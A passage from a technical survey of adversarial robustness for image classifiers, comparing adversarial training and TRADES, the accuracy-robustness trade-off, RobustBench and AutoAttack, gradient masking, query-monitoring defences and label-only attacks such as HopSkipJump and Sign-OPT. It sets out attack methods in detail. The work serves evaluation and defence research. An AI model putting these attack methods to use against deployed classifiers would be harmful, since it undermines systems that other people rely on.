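| Adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% | 12.70% | 40.26% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 11.36% | 39.50% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 15.08% | 28.31% |

Raising β from 1 to 6 added 3.7 points of natural error and removed 11.2 points of boundary error. These boundary errors are lower bounds, since a better attack could succeed on more images, but extending the attack to 1,000 steps lowered the β = 6 network's robust accuracy only to 56.43%.

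Weaker attacks reversed the ranking. Under an attack based on the L-BFGS optimiser, the β = 1 network kept 84.4% accuracy and the β = 6 network 81.6%. When an attack finds few of the images near the decision boundary, the measured error is mostly natural error, which is higher for the β = 6 network. A label-only attack with a small query budget could produce the same reversal if the evaluator reports accuracy under attack over the whole test set.

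These figures were the best in 2019, but the TRADES loss has since produced more robust networks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used it with β = 5 and 300 million synthetic images to reach 74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

### A task where the two goals conflict

Zhang and colleagues motivate TRADES with a task in which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in strips of width ε. With ε = 0.1, inputs from 0 to 0.1 are negative, those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on.

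A classifier that follows the strips makes no natural errors. But every input lies within 0.1 of a neighbouring strip, so an attacker can always change the prediction, and robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every input positive is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its prediction, so its robust error is also 50%. TRADES tends towards the first classifier as β approaches zero and towards the second as β grows without limit.

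Accuracy and robustness conflict here because the attacker can change an input enough to alter its correct label. An input moved from 0.05 to 0.12 becomes positive, but the classifier must still label it negative to avoid a robust error. Whether the same trade-off is unavoidable for photographs depends partly on whether their classes lie as close together as these strips.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

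Yang and colleagues, including the TRADES paper's first author, measured how far apart the classes are and concluded that the trade-off is not inherent. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, nearly seven times the usual ε of 0.031. Balls of radius ε around training images with different labels therefore never overlap. Yang and colleagues prove that if all possible images are separated in this way, a classifier that picks the nearest class is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. An earlier theoretical example by Tsipras and colleagues, often cited as evidence that the trade-off is inherent, needs an ε at least as large as the typical distance between the classes.

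This argument establishes that a suitable classifier exists for the images in the data set, but it establishes less about the altered images in between. When Bartoldson and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had changed by up to 8/255, they estimated that about 10% no longer fitted their original labels. A classifier that agreed with people on those images would be marked wrong. Their scaling laws also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. The human study was small, but it suggests that a modest part of the robust error at this ε is unavoidable.

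Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue for a much lower ceiling. Some photographs, such as one of a dog from behind that could pass for a cat, are ambiguous even before an attack, and requiring the same label for all nearby images adds to the ambiguity. They estimate that this limits certified robust accuracy, the accuracy that a certified defence can guarantee, to 67.49% on CIFAR-10. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the 74% that Bartoldson and colleagues measured. Either AutoAttack missed many adversarial examples or, more likely, the estimate overstates how much the classes overlap.

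### The case for limited data

Raghunathan and colleagues attribute most of the trade-off to having too little training data. They show in linear regression that adding correctly labelled, perturbed examples can make a model worse on ordinary inputs, even when a perfect model exists. Suppose the output depends on two inputs with true weights (1, 0), and the training data reveal nothing about either weight. A learner that prefers small weights chooses (0, 0). Adding one correct example with inputs (1, 1) and output 1 changes its choice to (0.5, 0.5), the smallest weights that fit the example. This halves the error in the first weight but creates an error in the second. If the inputs have variances 1 and 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. With enough examples, the learner would recover (1, 0).

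Their remedy, robust self-training, applies adversarial training or TRADES to the labelled images together with extra unlabelled ones, for which an ordinary classifier supplies the labels. It also includes an ordinary loss on the unchanged images. In noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this achieves robustness at no cost in ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled images and a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255, it reduced the cost without removing it:

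| Training method | Accuracy on unchanged images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Both defences improved in both accuracy and robustness, which could not happen if β and its equivalents only moved a network along a fixed trade-off between the two. The last two rows are best compared with ordinary self-training, which used the same extra images. Robust self-training was still less accurate than ordinary self-training, by 4.6 points with adversarial training and 6.7 points with TRADES.

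Closing the gap can take a very large amount of data. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct tasks where a perfectly robust classifier exists, but the number of examples needed to learn one grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Each example has many large features that determine the label through an arbitrary rule, and one tiny feature that reveals the label directly. An ordinary classifier uses the tiny feature, but a small perturbation erases it, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary rule almost case by case.

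CIFAR-10 seems to have some of this structure. When Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, only about 2% of the variance remained, yet an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy. In separate experiments with networks with robustness guarantees, doubling the training set added about 5 points of certified robust accuracy in the ℓ2 norm.

### The debate in 2026

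*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) analyses the tradeoff mathematically for two classes, allowing the classifier to divide the space in any way. Under mild conditions on the data, the decision boundary of the best robust classifier stays close to that of the best ordinary one. They are at most a constant times √ε apart, or a constant times ε if the ordinary boundary is smooth. The accuracy lost to robustness therefore vanishes as ε shrinks, provided the classifier is flexible enough.

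The result concerns the position of the boundary, so it does not directly give a loss in percentage points. The version for finite data also requires at least about ε^(−1.5d) samples, where d is the number of values in each image. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, that number has almost 7,000 digits. Morris and colleagues have shown that the trade-off need not be severe in principle, but little can be inferred from their guarantee about networks trained on 50,000 images.

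Unlimited data does not always remove the cost. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies classes that follow overlapping bell curves and shows that, except in the simplest case, adversarial training loses some ordinary accuracy for every ε above zero, even with infinite data. The two results are compatible because a cost can be above zero for every such ε and still shrink towards zero as ε does.

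Another possibility is that the training methods lose accuracy unnecessarily. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined CIFAR-10 training images that a network classifies correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual ε can make it misclassify. Weakening or removing the perturbations on just these images during adversarial training hardly changed the trained network's robustness, and weakening them by a suitable amount improved its ordinary accuracy. Doing the same to the other images badly damaged robustness. Standard adversarial training therefore gives up at least some accuracy without gaining robustness.

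None of this has yet eliminated the accuracy loss in practice. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 published robust models with undefended models of the same architecture or, where no figure existed, a closely related one. The robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ training, 3.5 points with ℓ2 training, and 8.5 points on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, the gap was 17.5 points. Only two robust models were more accurate than their undefended counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

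The evidence suggests that, at the usual ε, the trade-off comes mainly from limited data and imperfect training, with a smaller part that no classifier could avoid. More data may not be a practical solution, though. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that current methods would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to match human robustness on CIFAR-10, which would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

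## Choosing the models to attack and checking them first

The results of a decision-based attack depend heavily on the models that it targets. A good comparison includes five kinds:

- an undefended model with the same architecture as the defended ones
- an adversarially trained model
- a TRADES model
- a strong recent defence
- a defence that interferes with the queries themselves

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that tests of new ℓ∞ attacks have come to rely on two public models per data set, the adversarially trained model from Mądry and colleagues and the TRADES model from Zhang and colleagues. They argue that two models are too few and that some attacks may already be overfitted to them. New attacks also have little room to improve on earlier ones against these models. In a public ranking of attacks on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues,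 the best attack lowered robust accuracy by only 0.03 points more than the second best.

An attack that succeeds against a weak target can fail against a robust one. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks against robust ImageNet models. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, succeeded on 87.39% of images against an undefended model and on 2.17% against an adversarially trained model from 2020. The paper also found that models built to withstand strong white-box attacks held up better against attacks that don't use gradients. White-box results are therefore a reasonable guide to which targets will be hard to attack.

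The undefended model needs the same architecture as the defended one because the robustness gain is the distortion an attack needs on the defended model divided by the distortion it needs on the undefended one. If the two networks differ in size, the ratio mixes the effect of training with the effect of size. An evaluator may have to train the undefended network for CIFAR-10. Bunzel found a published undefended accuracy for exactly the same architecture for all 30 robust ImageNet models, but for only 41 of 98 CIFAR-10 models trained in the ℓ∞ norm. Training an undefended network takes far less computation than adversarial training.

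### Public checkpoints or new training runs

For the two baselines, a public checkpoint (a file of trained weights) is usually better than a newly trained network. Everyone who uses it attacks the same decision boundary, and other researchers have already tried to break it. New training runs can differ in stopping time and weight decay, which can change robust accuracy by 7 or 8 points. Researchers promoting a new attack also have little incentive to check whether their own copy of the defence is unusually weak.

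RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues started, keeps a public ranking of robust models and a library, the Model Zoo, that can load many of them with a few lines of code. The library helps because published checkpoints often differ in small details of architecture and input scaling. It does not include every ranked model. When Croce and colleagues described it, the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ ranking had 63 entries and the library had 39.

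After loading a checkpoint, the evaluator should measure its accuracy on unchanged test images and compare the result with the published figure. A gap of several percentage points suggests a mistake such as wrongly scaled inputs. This check would have caught the faulty baseline in the Sabre evaluation.

Retraining makes sense when a study is about the training method. To compare adversarial training with TRADES fairly, for example, a researcher needs networks with the same architecture, data and stopping rule, preferably trained with several random seeds for each method.

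In either case, a paper should state the architecture, the norm, the training ε, β for TRADES, any extra data, and the accuracy on unchanged images. Readers can easily miss that the standard TRADES checkpoint uses ε = 0.031, about 7.9/255, instead of the usual 8/255. The paper should also describe any extra data rather than only say whether it was used. RobustBench marks its leading CIFAR-10 model as using none, although a note beside the entry mentions 300 million synthetic images.

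### Detecting gradient masking

Gradient masking can also distort a comparison of attacks. When a label-only attack breaks a model that PGD could not, it appears to have beaten a strong defence, but PGD may have failed only because the model's gradients were masked.

Such a reversal is the clearest sign of masking. One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, defended with k-Winners-Take-All, had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. A stronger set of attacks lowered this to 18.50%, and more than 10 points of the drop came from Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

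Other signs come from watching a gradient attack as it runs. Li and colleagues use a measure called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which for the ℓ∞ norm is:

FOSC = ε · ‖g‖₁ − ⟨δ, g⟩

Here δ is the change the attack found, and g is the gradient of the loss at the changed image. ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and ⟨δ, g⟩ is the sum of the products of δ and g, pixel by pixel. If the gradient were constant, the first term would be the most that any allowed change could add to the loss, and the second would be what δ adds. A large FOSC therefore means that the attack stopped well short of the largest increase in loss that this gradient predicts.

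Suppose ε is 0.1 and the gradient for two pixels is (3, −1). If the attack changes the pixels by (0.1, −0.1), FOSC is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so the attack has converged. If it changes them by (0.1, 0.1), FOSC is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, because the second pixel has moved the wrong way.

Li and colleagues also use cosine similarity to measure how well the gradient signs at different attack steps agree. Low agreement means that the gradient direction keeps changing, as it does on a rugged loss surface.

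FOSC does not detect gradient masking when the gradient is almost zero everywhere, because both terms of the formula are then almost zero too and the attack appears to have converged. Defensive distillation produces such gradients, so a low FOSC is no substitute for an attack that does not use gradients.

### What AutoAttack runs

AutoAttack puts several of these checks into one standard test. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks in order, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

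1. APGD-CE, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and increases the cross-entropy loss.
2. APGD-DLR, the same search with a loss based on a ratio of differences between class scores.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
4. Square Attack, which makes random square-shaped changes and uses scores but no gradients.

The loss in APGD-DLR is a ratio that stays the same when every score is multiplied by the same number. Defensive distillation works by multiplying the scores in this way, so it would make the cross-entropy gradient vanish but leave the APGD-DLR loss usable.

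Users don't set any parameters for the four attacks, which removes one common way of making an attack accidentally weak. Using different attacks also helps, because attacks with similar success rates often break different images. On one CIFAR-100 network that Li and colleagues trained, robust accuracy was 23.9%, 21.3%, 21.7% and 24.3% under the four attacks separately, but 20.3% under all of them together.

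AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks, in which case the model may need an attack designed for it. RobustBench lists the result of this check as unknown for both standard baselines on CIFAR-10. A problem is unlikely because both models have withstood many other attacks, but the check is easy to run.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that simple detectors can spot nearly all of AutoAttack's images at ε = 8/255, and that the attacks become less effective as image resolution rises. Easy detection matters for judging real threats, but it doesn't change whether an adversarial example exists within ε. The resolution effect is more relevant here because it suggests treating ImageNet results with somewhat more caution than CIFAR-10 results.

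### RobustBench's rules and the current leaders

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank models at fixed limits on the perturbation size, ε. For ℓ∞ attacks, ε is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. For ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, it is 0.5.

To qualify, a model must have generally non-zero gradients with respect to its input, always return the same output for the same image, and classify without running an optimisation loop. Croce and colleagues exclude models that break these rules because these designs often stop standard attacks without making the network much more robust. Entrants must also have a public paper and share their checkpoint with the organisers, who repeat the evaluation. The organisers may temporarily list a model without a checkpoint, but they mark its result as unverified.

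The table gives RobustBench results for CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm. The last column is calculated from the two before it and shows the share of correctly classified images that AutoAttack could alter to make the model misclassify them.

| Model | Architecture | Extra images | Accuracy on unchanged images | Robust accuracy | AutoAttack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Wide ResNet-28-10 | none | 94.78% | 0.0% | 100% |
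| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | Wide ResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% | 49.5% |
| Adversarial training with early stopping (Rice and colleagues) | Wide ResNet-34-20 | none | 85.34% | 53.42% | 37.4% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | Wide ResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% | 37.5% |
| Gowal and colleagues | Wide ResNet-70-16 | unlabelled photographs | 91.10% | 65.88% | 27.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | Wide ResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% |

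TRADES now ranks 67th of 99 entries, about 21 points below the leader in robust accuracy, and the original adversarially trained model ranks 79th, about 30 points below. Both baselines are also less accurate on unchanged images.

Much of the gap comes from larger networks and more data. The best model with the same Wide ResNet-34-10 architecture and no listed extra or synthetic images reaches 58.04%, only 5 points above TRADES. So the baselines are still useful for studying the training methods, but results on them are weak evidence of how an attack would perform against the most robust networks.

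The early-stopped model matches TRADES almost exactly, although its network is twice as wide. Some of the 9-point gap between the usual two checkpoints may therefore reflect when training stopped rather than the training loss. The early-stopped model is worth adding if the evaluation has room for another target.

The success rates in the last column also provide a check on new results. If a label-only attack at the same ε fooled the original adversarially trained model on 60% of the images that the model classifies correctly, it would beat AutoAttack by more than 10 percentage points with much less information. That is possible, but a bug or a wrongly loaded model is more likely.

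The best known robust accuracy, which RobustBench reports alongside the AutoAttack score, is the better basis for choosing a target, because ranking by AutoAttack alone can put the wrong model first. For example, MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained robust network to remove small variations in its internal features. With it, a CIFAR-10 model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, above the 73.71% of the network it was built on. But an attack that computed gradients using a smooth approximation of the added operation lowered this to 73.10%. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench gives a MeanSparse model 44.78% under AutoAttack but a best known figure of 42.25%, just below another model's 42.66%.

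On ImageNet, a MeanSparse model also has the highest AutoAttack score in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison, with 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% accuracy on unchanged images. Given what happened on the two smaller data sets, the robust figure could easily be a couple of percentage points too high. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so the top models may not be the best defences of late 2026.

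### MIMIR as a recent defence

MIMIR is a plausible choice for the recent defence, at least on ImageNet. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) designed it mainly for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Adversarial training from scratch works poorly on these networks, so MIMIR adds a training stage beforehand.

In that stage, an attack perturbs the image, and the algorithm hides 75% of the patches. The network must reconstruct the unperturbed image from the remaining patches. An extra penalty discourages its internal features from carrying more information about the perturbed input than reconstruction requires. Finally, the trainer discards the part that reconstructs images, adds a classifier and applies ordinary adversarial training or TRADES.

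MIMIR is thus an addition to the two baselines rather than a replacement for them. On a small transformer trained on CIFAR-10, it made a large difference to both:

| Training | Accuracy on unchanged images | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 75.36% | 26.17% |
| MIMIR, then adversarial training | 88.11% | 53.18% |
| TRADES | 74.96% | 24.90% |
| MIMIR, then TRADES | 88.19% | 51.70% |

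The comparison is not quite equal because the MIMIR networks had 800 epochs of pre-training and 100 of adversarial training, while the others had 300 epochs in total. Still, it shows how much architecture matters, as an adversarially trained transformer can be little more than half as robust as the standard adversarially trained checkpoint.

Even with MIMIR, the small CIFAR-10 transformer only equals the 2019 TRADES checkpoint in robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' network is a much better choice for a hard CIFAR-10 target. MIMIR's ImageNet results are more competitive. With ViT-B, a mid-sized transformer, it reached 54.28% robust accuracy, against 50.30% for an earlier method that also used pre-training. With the larger Swin-L, it effectively tied with a rival method, at 59.68% against 59.56%, but needed a third as many epochs of final training.

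### TRADES runs that look more robust than they are

A retrained TRADES model needs particular care. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with TRADES on CIFAR-100 and found that identical settings could produce very different results, depending only on the random seed. For each run, they kept the version that did best against a 10-step PGD attack on validation images. Two runs with β = 3 show the problem:

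| Run | Unchanged images | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable network looks like the better choice on ordinary accuracy and PGD, but it is only half as robust as the regular one under AutoAttack. Square Attack was the weakest of AutoAttack's four components on the regular network but by far the strongest on the unstable one. A label-only attack tested on the unstable network could appear to defeat TRADES when it had only defeated a faulty copy.

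To measure how often this happens, Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. They trained ten networks for each combination of β and batch size, with a learning rate of 0.1, and found these numbers of unstable runs:

| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
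| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 3 with a batch size of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.1 and none at 0.01. All three runs at β = 1 that lowered the rate during training, as most recipes do, were still unstable. Their accuracy averaged 28.8% under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

The cause is probably similar to what makes single-step adversarial training fail. The TRADES penalty shrinks when the network becomes robust, but it also shrinks when the loss becomes so rugged that the search no longer finds a damaging change to the image.

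Several observations support this explanation. In an unstable run, accuracy on attacked training images sometimes rose above accuracy on unchanged ones, which should not happen if the attack works. FOSC rose sharply at the same time. In the epoch when the instability began, the weight gradients of the penalty term spiked, while those of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. Most of this evidence comes from a single seed, so it is only suggestive.

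Some unstable runs recovered without help. Typically, a difficult batch led to an unusually large training step and a small loss of accuracy, after which FOSC fell almost to zero. Li and colleagues based their remedy on this. They check FOSC after every epoch and, if it exceeds a threshold, add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. They also do not select any version of the network with a high FOSC.

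With the remedy, average accuracy under AutoAttack on the previously unstable seeds rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in regular runs. Accuracy on unchanged images fell from 54.2% to 52.9%, and accuracy under PGD fell from 27.6% to 24.5%. The repaired networks would therefore look slightly worse on those two measures alone.

TRADES seems to need less caution in the usual setting than Li and colleagues advise. They conclude that researchers should not fully trust it as a baseline for tasks with many classes unless they apply the remedy. But on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 256, none of their six runs at β = 6 was unstable, and the public TRADES checkpoint is only about 3.5 points less accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD. Their warning applies mainly to new runs with a small β or more classes.

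### Defences that act on the queries

Adversarial training and TRADES change only the network's weights. The trained network still always returns the same label for the same image and stores no record of earlier queries. An attacker can therefore locate its decision boundary as precisely as that of an undefended network.

The basic tool is a binary search along the line between the original image and one that the network misclassifies. At each step, the attacker queries the label of the midpoint and keeps the half on which the label changes. Ten queries shrink the segment containing the decision boundary by a factor of 1,024. Robust training can move the boundary further from the original image, but it does not make this search less reliable.

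Randomised defences can give the same image different labels on different queries. The random noise defence adds fresh Gaussian noise to every image before classifying it, and another method randomly crops and resizes the image. As a result, a binary search for the decision boundary can keep the wrong half of the line it is searching.

Adding noise as a defence can lower accuracy on ordinary images. *Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) cites a CIFAR-10 example involving PopSkipJump, a label-only attack designed for noisy answers. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.07, or about 18 brightness levels, raised robust accuracy against the attack by almost 13% but lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 30%. Preserving ordinary accuracy required noise below 0.02, whereas reaching more than 70% robust accuracy required 0.05.

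Zimmer and colleagues reduce this drawback by using the defence only when the network's confidence, its highest class probability, falls below a threshold. The network classifies most ordinary images with high confidence, but at the boundary between two classes the two leading probabilities are equal, so neither can exceed one half. In one example, an attack blends images of a cat and a bird and produces an image with probabilities of 0.441 for bird and 0.440 for cat. An attacker looking for the boundary has to submit images like this.

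Across the defences tested, the threshold improved robust accuracy against PopSkipJump by at most 9% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100, and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 2%. Against SurFree, another label-only attack, the largest improvement was 34%, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

Such a threshold may be harder to combine with adversarial training. Croce and colleagues found that most ℓ∞-trained models are significantly underconfident, so a threshold chosen for an undefended network would probably add noise to many harmless images.

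A randomised defence also needs a separate row in any results table. RobustBench does not accept such models, because their robust accuracy can vary from run to run. Their results against query attacks are not comparable with the AutoAttack results for adversarial training and TRADES. The comparison should exclude defences that alter only the scores a model returns, since a label-only attacker does not use those scores.

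Query monitoring looks for signs of an attack in the stream of images, without changing the model's answers. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes several such systems. An early one compares each image with others from the same account. Blacklight turns sections of each image into short codes called hashes and looks for overlaps with a database of hashes from all users. PIHA uses a hash designed to give similar codes to images that look alike.

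Similar images can also come from harmless sources, such as a fixed security camera that sends thousands of nearly identical frames. Lee and colleagues therefore add a second test, which examines how the network's class probabilities change over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the probabilities are correlated in a way that those of ordinary video frames should not be.

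Tests of the combined system covered four attacks, including the label-only Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack. Its true positive rate (the share of attacks detected) reached 1.00, with a false positive rate (the share of harmless cases flagged) of at most 0.06. Existing detectors had rates of 0.97 and 0.42, respectively.

Monitoring does not move the decision boundary or reduce classification accuracy, but even a false positive rate of 0.06 could mean 600 false alarms in 10,000 harmless cases. An evaluator who includes a monitored model should therefore report the attack success rate, how many queries each attack makes before detection, and how often the monitor flags ordinary use.

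## Choosing the attacks and understanding how they use labels

The evaluator needs attacks that search in different ways, because a model may resist one kind of search but be vulnerable to another. Some decision-based attacks move along the decision boundary towards the original image. Some look for the direction in which the boundary is closest to the original image. Others change every pixel value by the same amount and look only for the best pattern of increases and decreases.

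The table shows the norms and goals for which researchers have designed or tested each attack.

| Attack | What it searches | Norm | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | the boundary | ℓ2 | both |
| HopSkipJump | the boundary | ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | both |
| GeoDA | the boundary | ℓ2 and others | untargeted |
| Tangent Attack | the boundary | ℓ2 | both |
| OPT, Sign-OPT, Prior-OPT | directions | ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | both |
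| ARS-OPT | directions | ℓ2 | both |
| RayS, ADBA | sign patterns | ℓ∞ | untargeted |
| DPAttack | sign patterns | ℓ∞, also ℓ2 | untargeted |

Most of these attacks use binary search to locate the boundary on a line. This works best if the label changes only once along the line. If it changes several times, the search still finds a crossing, but there may be a nearer one.

### Following the boundary

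The Boundary Attack starts from random noise that the model mislabels or, in a targeted attack, from a picture of the target class. At each step, it makes a random move that keeps the distance to the original image the same, then queries the label. If the new image is still adversarial, the attack moves slightly towards the original and queries again. It undoes any move that restores the correct label.

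The attack's rule for setting step size relies on the boundary being nearly flat at small scales, so about half of the sideways steps should leave the image adversarial. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary to look flat, and the attack shortens them. Brendel and colleagues treat the attack as finished when the steps towards the original image are close to zero.

The Boundary Attack makes little use of rejected moves, although they also show where the boundary lies. HopSkipJumpAttack, or HopSkipJump for short, uses accepted and rejected moves alike to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. Each round has three stages:

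1. A binary search between the current adversarial image and the original finds a point just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. The attack adds many tiny random changes to this point and queries each result. It adds up the changes that keep the label wrong and subtracts those that restore the correct one. The total points roughly along the normal.
3. The attack jumps in that direction, away from the correct label. It first tries a jump equal to the distance from the original divided by the square root of the round number, and halves it until the label is wrong.

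The next binary search brings the image back towards the original. In the ℓ∞ version, the attack keeps only the signs of the estimated normal, so every pixel value moves by the same amount.

Most of the queries go to the second stage. Chen and colleagues use 100√t random changes in round t, so the first five rounds need about 100, 141, 173, 200 and 224 queries, or 838 in total. On CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm, each binary search takes about 18 more. An attacker with 1,000 queries can therefore make about five jumps, using more than four-fifths of the queries to decide where to jump.

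For a CIFAR-10 image at an ℓ2 distance of 3 from the original, HopSkipJump's random changes have an ℓ2 norm of about 0.001, or less than a hundredth of a brightness level per pixel value. An ordinary image file would round such changes away, so HopSkipJump in this form needs a model that accepts fractional brightness levels. Evaluators running the attack on their own computers can use such a model, but a public service may not accept fractional levels.

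HopSkipJump's convergence proof requires a smooth boundary and exact gradients. Even then, it guarantees only convergence to a point where the gradient lines up with the direction from the original image, and a closer adversarial example may exist elsewhere.

GeoDA depends more heavily on the boundary being flat. It approximates the nearby boundary as a flat surface and moves from the original image along that surface's normal. *GeoDA* (2020) argues that boundaries of deep networks curve so little near ordinary images that a few queries are enough to estimate the normal. When Xu and colleagues attacked an undefended Swin Transformer, GeoDA's mean ℓ2 distortion after 2,000 queries was 36.9, against 45.9 for HopSkipJump. After 10,000 queries, HopSkipJump had the lower distortion, at 10.6 against 19.1, possibly because errors from the flat approximation matter more as the distortion shrinks.

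Tangent Attack also estimates a normal, but it chooses the next image by drawing an imaginary hemisphere near the boundary and moving to the point where a line from the original image just touches the hemisphere. This made little difference in untargeted attacks on the Swin Transformer, but it reduced the mean distortion of targeted attacks after 2,000 queries from 51.0 to 40.7. According to *CGBA* (2023), a straight search along the normal may miss the misclassified region when the boundary is strongly curved, so its attack follows a semicircle instead.

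### Minimising the distance along a ray

A label jumps from right to wrong without any values in between, so an attacker can't follow its slope. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, avoid this problem by searching over directions instead of images. Their attack, OPT, minimises the following function:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which the model mislabels x + λθ/‖θ‖

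Here θ is a direction, and g(θ) is the distance from the image x to the boundary in that direction. A small change in θ usually changes this distance only slightly, so an attack can follow the slope of g even though the label has no slope to follow. OPT's convergence proof requires the slope of g to change smoothly.

The two-pixel linear classifier from the account of adversarial training illustrates this. With weights (2, −1), it gives the image (0.5, 0.2) a score of 0.8. Lowering only the first pixel brings the score to zero after a change of 0.4. Lowering the first pixel and raising the second by the same amount brings it to zero at an ℓ2 distance of 0.377. The best direction, (−2, 1), reduces that distance to 0.358.

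OPT estimates the slope of g by turning the ray slightly in 20 random directions and measuring the new distance each time. Each measurement needs a binary search, so a single estimate can easily take several hundred queries.

Sign-OPT (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) needs only one query for each new direction it tries. It queries the image that lies at the old distance in the new direction, which avoids having to measure the new distance. If the model mislabels that image, the boundary is closer in the new direction, and if the label is still correct, the boundary is farther away.

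In the two-pixel example, suppose the current direction is (−1, 0), with a distance of 0.4. Turning it to (−1, 0.1) at the same distance gives a score of −0.036, so the label is wrong and the turn helps. Turning it to (−1, −0.1) instead gives a score of 0.044, so the label is still correct and the turn makes things worse.

Sign-OPT tests 200 random turns in this way, adds them up with the appropriate signs and uses the sum to update θ. It then uses a few more queries to choose the step length and measure the new distance. Before the first update, it tries 100 random directions and starts from the best one. A budget of 1,000 queries therefore allows at most four updates.

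This slow start shows in comparisons with HopSkipJump. On the Swin Transformer, Sign-OPT's mean ℓ2 distortion was 53.4 after 2,000 queries, compared with 45.9 for HopSkipJump. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT was slightly ahead, at 9.9 against 10.6, so the query budget can determine which attack looks stronger.

### How accurate the estimated gradient is

Sign-OPT's accuracy depends on γ, the cosine of the angle between the estimated gradient and the true one. A cosine of 1 means that they point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove that the average of γ² is:

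E[γ²] = (1/d) · (2(q − 1)/π + 1)

Here d is the number of values in the image and q is the number of random directions tested. The formula assumes these directions are at right angles to one another and that every query gives the correct sign. The original Sign-OPT draws its directions independently, but in so many dimensions they are nearly at right angles.

The derivation starts by scaling the true gradient to length 1 and writing g₁, …, g_q for its components along the tested directions. The sum of q perpendicular unit vectors has length √q, so the cosine is (|g₁| + … + |g_q|)/√q. Squaring the sum in brackets gives q squares, which average 1/d each, and q(q − 1) cross terms, which average 2/(πd) each. Dividing the total by q gives the formula.

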